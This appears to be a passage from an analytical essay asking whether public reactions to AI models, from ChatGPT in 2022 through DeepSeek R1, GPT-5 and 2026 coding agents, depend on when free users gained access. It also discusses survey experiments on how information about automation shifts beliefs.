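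|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | early 2022 | January 2022, for developers (the related InstructGPT) | 30 November 2022 | the following days |
| DeepSeek R1 | September 2024 (o1-preview) | 12 September 2024, for ChatGPT subscribers | 20 November 2024 (limited preview), 20 January 2025 (R1) | 25–27 January 2025 |
| GPT-5 | December 2024 (o3 announced) | April 2025 (o3) | 7 August 2025 | August 2025, mostly disappointment |
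| Coding agents | mid-2025 | mid-2025, for paying customers | July 2026, in ChatGPT's desktop app | February 2026 |

The timing fits well for ChatGPT. The reaction to free reasoning models came two months late, and the alarm about coding agents came five months before free ChatGPT users got access to one.

### ChatGPT in November 2022

According to OpenAI's launch post, ChatGPT ran on a model from the GPT-3.5 series, which had finished training in early 2022. Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt*, by the journalist Garrison Lovely, dates two earlier models with similar technology, InstructGPT and GPT-3, to January 2022 and May 2020. Yet the public began to react only when OpenAI put a free chatbot on the web, which gained a million users in five days, as Willison (2025) recalls. Many of these users had probably never used a language model, so they saw more than two years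 of progress at once.

OpenAI's staff didn't expect this reaction. John Schulman, who led the team that developed ChatGPT, told Manke, a writer at UC Berkeley, that no one at OpenAI was very excited about a chatbot built on a weaker model because they had already trained GPT-4. The roughly 30 or 40 friends and relatives who tested it liked it but didn't rave about it. Khaleej Times' *How ChatGPT kicked off an AI arms race* reports that some employees thought a chatbot built on a two-year-old model might seem boring. Staff were comparing it with the unreleased GPT-4, while the public compared it with Siri or had nothing to compare it with.

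Schulman attributed the success to ease of use. ChatGPT was simpler to use than earlier models of similar quality and made things up slightly less often. People also showed each other what it could do. The launch widened access and made the technology easier to use at the same time, so we can't tell from this episode which mattered more. But access alone clearly wasn't enough, since Meta had released a chatbot called BlenderBot a few months earlier and it flopped. Meta also withdrew another AI project, Galactica, after three days.

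GPT-4 fits the hypothesis less well, since warnings about AI drew attention during the 14 months that free users waited for a model as good. Obsolete describes how the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio warned that advanced AI could threaten humanity's existence, an open letter called for a six-month pause in frontier research, and hundreds of researchers and company leaders signed a statement about the risk of extinction. Obsolete also describes a smaller reaction in December 2024, when OpenAI announced o3, about four months before subscribers could use it.

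### DeepSeek R1 in January 2025

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. By the following Monday, its free app had overtaken ChatGPT in downloads from Apple's app store and investors were selling technology shares around the world. Carew, Cooper and Banerjee reported for Reuters that the chipmaker Nvidia lost $592.7 billion in market value that day, a record for a Wall Street company, and that the Nasdaq index fell 3.1%.

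Free access is an obvious explanation for the popularity of DeepSeek's app. OpenAI charged between $20 and $200 a month for its best reasoning models, and The Pragmatic Engineer says the app became popular partly because it offered much the same for free. A free ChatGPT user who switched from GPT-4o to R1 got a model that scored about ten points higher on the ECI.

But people could already use a free reasoning model from the same company, and its release had caused no panic. On 20 November 2024, DeepSeek (2024) opened a preview of R1 on its website and claimed that it matched o1-preview on two mathematics benchmarks. *Reasoning Revealed* confirms that the preview was free, with a limit of 50 messages a day, which is more than most people need.

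Google provides a second test of whether people were reacting to the arrival of free reasoning. If they were, some of the shock should have come from Google. In December, it released a reasoning model, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, which was also free (Latent.Space, 2025). One day after R1 came out, Google quietly released an update that beat R1 on most benchmarks, according to Every. In *I spent two days testing DeepSeek R1*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee (2025) found R1 and Google's model about equally good. On ten trick questions, R1 got three right, Google's model four and OpenAI's o1-pro five.

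Platformer's *DeepSeek is also a design story* gives three reasons for DeepSeek's success: R1 was free, it came from China when many Americans thought Chinese AI was much further behind, and it showed users its reasoning as it worked. All three were also true of the November preview, so they can't explain the timing by themselves. By late January, DeepSeek also had a popular app, a model nearly as good as the full o1, and weights anyone could download.

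DeepSeek said it had spent only $5.6 million developing its model, Fortune (2025) reported, and it charged developers $2.19 per million tokens of output when OpenAI charged $60 for o1. Nvidia's shareholders worried that companies might need fewer chips than they had thought. This was a reaction to price, and an equally strong model from an American company with a large budget would probably not have caused it.

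Mass access may still have influenced when the shares fell. R1 had been out for a week by then, but the app had reached the top of the charts only that weekend. Looking back in August, the blogger Zvi wrote in *GPT-5* that the market had suddenly noticed facts that were already known and had misunderstood others. The app's success may have drawn investors' attention to the known facts.

The reaction then changed what other companies offered for free. OpenAI opened o3-mini to free users on 31 January, and TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to the DeepSeek buzz* presents this as an attempt to regain attention, although OpenAI was already planning to release its o3 models. Microsoft made o1 free in its Copilot assistant, where it had cost $20 a month. Pastor's *Using OpenAI's o1 Model Used to Cost $20* attributes that decision to DeepSeek. Changes in access can therefore follow a public reaction as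 well as cause one, which makes it harder to tell from the dates alone which came first.

### How big a step GPT-5 was

GPT-5 should have been the best example of bunching. Free users moved from GPT-4o, which scores 128.8, to GPT-5, which scores 150.0. They gained 21 points, compared with 13 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. Subscribers who already used o3, which scores 147.1, gained only 3. The hypothesis therefore predicts amazement among free users and little reaction from experienced subscribers.

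Yet GPT-5 "landed with a thud", according to Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy* (2025). Users posted its simple mistakes in mathematics and geography. One reason is that few free users saw the full 21 points, because the router gave most of them quick, weaker answers. On Artificial Analysis's own index (2025), GPT-5 scored 68 at high reasoning effort, 67 at medium and 64 at low, but only 44 at minimal, close to GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1 scores 138 on Epoch's scale, which gives the following rough estimates.

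| User | Before | After | Step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free user whose question went to reasoning | GPT-4o, 128.8 | GPT-5, 150.0 | +21 |
| Free user who had used up ten messages | GPT-4o, 128.8 | GPT-5 mini, 146 | +17 |
| Free user who got a quick answer | GPT-4o, 128.8 | about 138 | +9 |
| Subscriber who used o3 and still got reasoning | o3, 147.1 | GPT-5, 150.0 | +3 |
| Subscriber who used o3 and got a quick answer | o3, 147.1 | about 138 | −9 |

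The fast model in ChatGPT wasn't identical to the version that Artificial Analysis tested, so the 138 is approximate. The score for GPT-5 mini is also a best case that applies when the model has time to reason. Still, someone who had chosen o3 from the old menu could open ChatGPT on launch day and get noticeably worse answers from a model with a higher number in its name.

Altman's early figures, which Willison quoted, allow an estimate of the average step. About 7% of free users and 24% of Plus subscribers now used reasoning on a given day, and 7% of Plus subscribers had done so before. Suppose that everyone else had been using GPT-4o and now got quick answers, and that the subscribers who had already used reasoning had used o3 and continued to get reasoning. Then

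average step, free = 0.93 × 9 + 0.07 × 21 ≈ 10 points

average step, Plus = 0.76 × 9 + 0.17 × 21 + 0.07 × 3 ≈ 11 points

These averages are probably too high, because a person who used reasoning once in a day counts as if every answer had used it. But they suggest that the typical subscriber saw about the same improvement as the typical free user. Only the minority who had already been using the best model saw little change.

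Fast Company (2025) links GPT-5's muted reception to how few people had used reasoning models before. But those new to reasoning had the most to gain, so this explains the reception only if most of them still didn't get reasoning after the launch. Altman's figures suggest that they didn't. Platformer's *GPT-5 is alive* predicted that the launch would give tens of millions of people their first contact with OpenAI's reasoning models. With several hundred million free users, the 7% who used reasoning would be tens of millions, but the other 93% still didn't use it.

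A ten-point step is still about as large as the one from GPT-4o to R1, which people greeted with delight and alarm. The size of the step can't explain the difference in reactions, but expectations can explain some of it. Few people outside China had heard of DeepSeek, whereas Altman had told reporters that talking to GPT-5 felt like talking to "a PhD-level expert in any topic", according to Fortune.

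OpenAI also removed older models without warning, including GPT-4o, which many people were attached to and whose flattering style they missed. Within a day or so, it promised to restore GPT-4o for Plus subscribers, 9to5Mac (2025) reported. Anger about losing a familiar companion isn't a judgement about AI progress, but the complaints appear in the same feeds and add to the impression that the new model is bad. In the same announcement, Altman said that traffic from developers had about doubled in 24 hours. Developers apparently liked GPT-5 more than the headlines suggested, although some of that traffic must have come from people trying it out.

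### Why the press wrote about a slowdown

New Scientist wrote that GPT-5's modest gains suggested AI progress was slowing down, the New Yorker asked what would happen if AI didn't get much better, and the Financial Times asked whether AI was "hitting a wall". Obsolete objects mainly that these articles compared GPT-5 with rivals that were a few months old, while people remembered GPT-4 as a leap over much older technology. OpenAI had released GPT-4o, o1 and o3 between GPT-4 and GPT-5, so people had already credited most of the progress to those models. Zvi makes the same point and adds that many people tested plain GPT-5 when they should have tested the reasoning version.

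Frequent releases break progress into small steps for anyone who keeps up with them, and journalists who cover AI usually do. Fast Company's writer disclosed that he paid for ChatGPT Plus, and Platformer's writer regularly used o3. Two writers are a tiny sample, but if they are typical, the journalists who told the public about GPT-5 were among the people for whom it changed the least.

Benchmarks added to the impression. New Scientist's reporter told Obsolete that scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, had jumped from 44% with GPT-3 to 86% with GPT-4, but rose only a few points with GPT-5. No model could have repeated the earlier jump, because GPT-4 was already within 14 points of the maximum score. On SWE-bench Verified, a harder test of real programming problems, GPT-4 Turbo solved 2.8% and GPT-5 solved 65%.

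METR's estimates of task length have no upper limit of this kind. Obsolete gives them as nine seconds for GPT-3, five minutes for GPT-4 and two hours and 17 minutes for GPT-5. The length grew 33-fold from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and 27-fold from GPT-4 to GPT-5, which Obsolete describes as a relative slowdown. But the second increase took 29 months, compared with 34 for the first. Task length therefore doubled every 6.7 months between GPT-3 and GPT-4 and every 6.1 months between GPT-4 and GPT-5, a slightly faster pace.

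The sceptics had a better case about the most recent months. Artificial Analysis ranked GPT-5 first but said its lead over o3 wasn't comparable to the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4. GPT-5 gained three points over o3 in just under four months, a rate of about 9 a year, compared with the 14 a year that Epoch AI measured for the period since September 2024. But at 14 a year the gain would have been only a little over 4 points, and the scores aren't precise enough to distinguish that from 3, so one launch isn't good evidence of a slowdown.

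Miles Brundage, who used to head OpenAI's work on preparing for AGI, offered an explanation based on tiers. As Zvi summarises it, AI improves steadily at any given price and speed, but the improvement looks faster to people who follow the more expensive reasoning models, and faster still to those who see internal ones. The Financial Times had quoted Brundage saying that people would naturally focus more on applications than on abstract ideas like AGI, but had left out his next sentence, which said the technology was still advancing very rapidly. It restored the sentence after he complained. Obsolete concludes that the newspaper had settled on its story in advance, but one shortened quotation is weak evidence for that.

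The story also reached people who couldn't check it against their own experience. Dave Kasten, a policy analyst, said that "tons of people who barely use AI" in Washington had asked him about GPT-5's failure. Some weren't allowed to use a particular model at work and knew only a different one from home. Zvi thinks the administration got only a new talking point from the launch, for views it already held, which fits David Sacks.

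### Coding agents in the winter of 2025–26

Agents are the clearest case of the public reacting to a capability before access was free. Claude Code was already earning Anthropic a lot of money in the summer of 2025. In early February 2026, Anthropic released a tool that adapted its AI assistant to industries such as law and finance, and software shares plummeted. Shumer's essay followed within days. According to Eadicicco, Claude Cowork, an agent for office work, required a plan that cost at least $20 a month, and OpenAI's Codex was also mainly for paying customers. She cites a June 2025 estimate by Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, that only 3% of AI users paid.

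Investors did not need to wait for the other 97%. Share prices reflect expected earnings for years to come, so a product that might replace legal software matters to shareholders before many lawyers have tried it. Investors can also be wrong about this. Eadicicco mentions research by the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI in which leading models produced flawed work on jobs such as visualising data and programming video games. The fall in share prices shows that investors were worried, but it is weaker evidence of what the agents could do.

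It is less clear whether anyone outside markets and the technology industry reacted. In May, Free Systems' *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* argued that Americans disliked AI but didn't care much about it, since it wasn't among the 20 issues they considered most important. However, the survey it cites was from January, so it can't show what people thought after February, and AI was already the issue rising fastest in importance. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) wrote in a paper dated 2 March that AI had not become a strongly polarising political issue in advanced democracies, but that was only weeks after software shares fell. Karpathy's anecdote about non-technical people trying OpenClaw suggests that hands-on use still matters to individuals.

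A fairer test of the hypothesis would be to check whether public concern rose in July 2026, when OpenAI made Codex and Work available to free users in the desktop app. No survey seems to have measured this. Many free users may never have opened the app, just as nearly all of them ignored the o3-mini button in 2025, so even that date may be too early to expect a change in public concern.

### Reactions to models that few people could use

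Several of the strongest reactions of 2026 were to models that the public couldn't try. US officials called in the heads of the big banks on the day Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, and European authorities worried about the model without having access to it. Mathematicians argued for weeks about proofs from a model that OpenAI still hasn't released. In November, METR's assessment of Anthropic led many people to change their forecasts, although they hadn't gained access to anything new.

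In each case, an organisation told a small group about a capability that mattered to their work. Bankers could understand what Mythos might do to their systems without chatting with it. Such reactions can be fast, but they depend heavily on who makes the claim, because the audience can't check it with a model of its own.

The hypothesis therefore seems to fit ordinary users better than institutions. Familiarity may also explain reactions that the hypothesis attributes to access. ChatGPT gave the public something new to do, and R1 let people watch a machine reason, many of them for the first time. GPT-5 looked like the ChatGPT people already had, and a ten-point improvement is hard to notice when the interface is the same and the questions are easy.

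### Would better information change reactions?

If lack of access delays people's reactions, telling them what AI can do, or soon will, might lead them to react sooner. Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested a version of this idea in a March 2024 survey experiment, which UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug* (2025) summarises. They randomly assigned 2,440 US adults to four groups. Three groups read that experts expected AI to replace workers in many professions, from software engineers to nurses, with the date given as 2026, 2030 or 2060 depending on the group. The fourth group read no timeline. Everyone then estimated when AI would take over their own job and other people's, said how worried they were, and gave their views on policies such as retraining and universal basic income.

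Nearer dates generally didn't make people more worried about jobs or more supportive of the policies. Taken together, the three groups that read a forecast were somewhat more concerned about unemployment than the control group, but their views on policy were no different. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports that, of the three dates, only 2060 raised worry significantly on its own. Menon and Zhang suggest that people may have found the distant date more believable.

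With about 610 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect a difference between two groups of about 0.16 standard deviations, so it could have missed a small effect of nearer dates, but probably not a large one. The researchers call Americans' beliefs about automation "stubborn". That may be too harsh, because a person who reads that AI will replace nurses within two years can reasonably doubt it. The experiment also measured people's reactions right after they read a short written forecast, so it can't show how people would respond to seeing an agent do a day of their own work.

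Haslberger and colleagues review earlier experiments with similar results. In one series, also by Zhang, information about automation changed people's beliefs about the risks but not the policies they wanted. In another, by Gallego and colleagues, it increased support for slowing technological change but not for compensating workers. They also cite evidence that information often fails to change behaviour where real exposure to a technology does. This partly supports the view that access matters more than information. However, their own participants became more relaxed about AI after using ChatGPT, so greater access doesn't necessarily make people more alarmed.

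In a newer experiment, *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, Bottan and Preuss (2026) planned to show 1,500 people one of three short films in June: on how technology can replace workers, how it can make them more productive, or an unrelated idea from economics. They would then ask about jobs, incomes, redistribution and AI regulation, and offer participants a chance to improve their skills, to test whether the films affected behaviour as well as opinions. The public registration lists no results. The films explain economics and don't show what current models can do, so we couldn't infer from even a large effect whether people who had seen the best models at work would react sooner.
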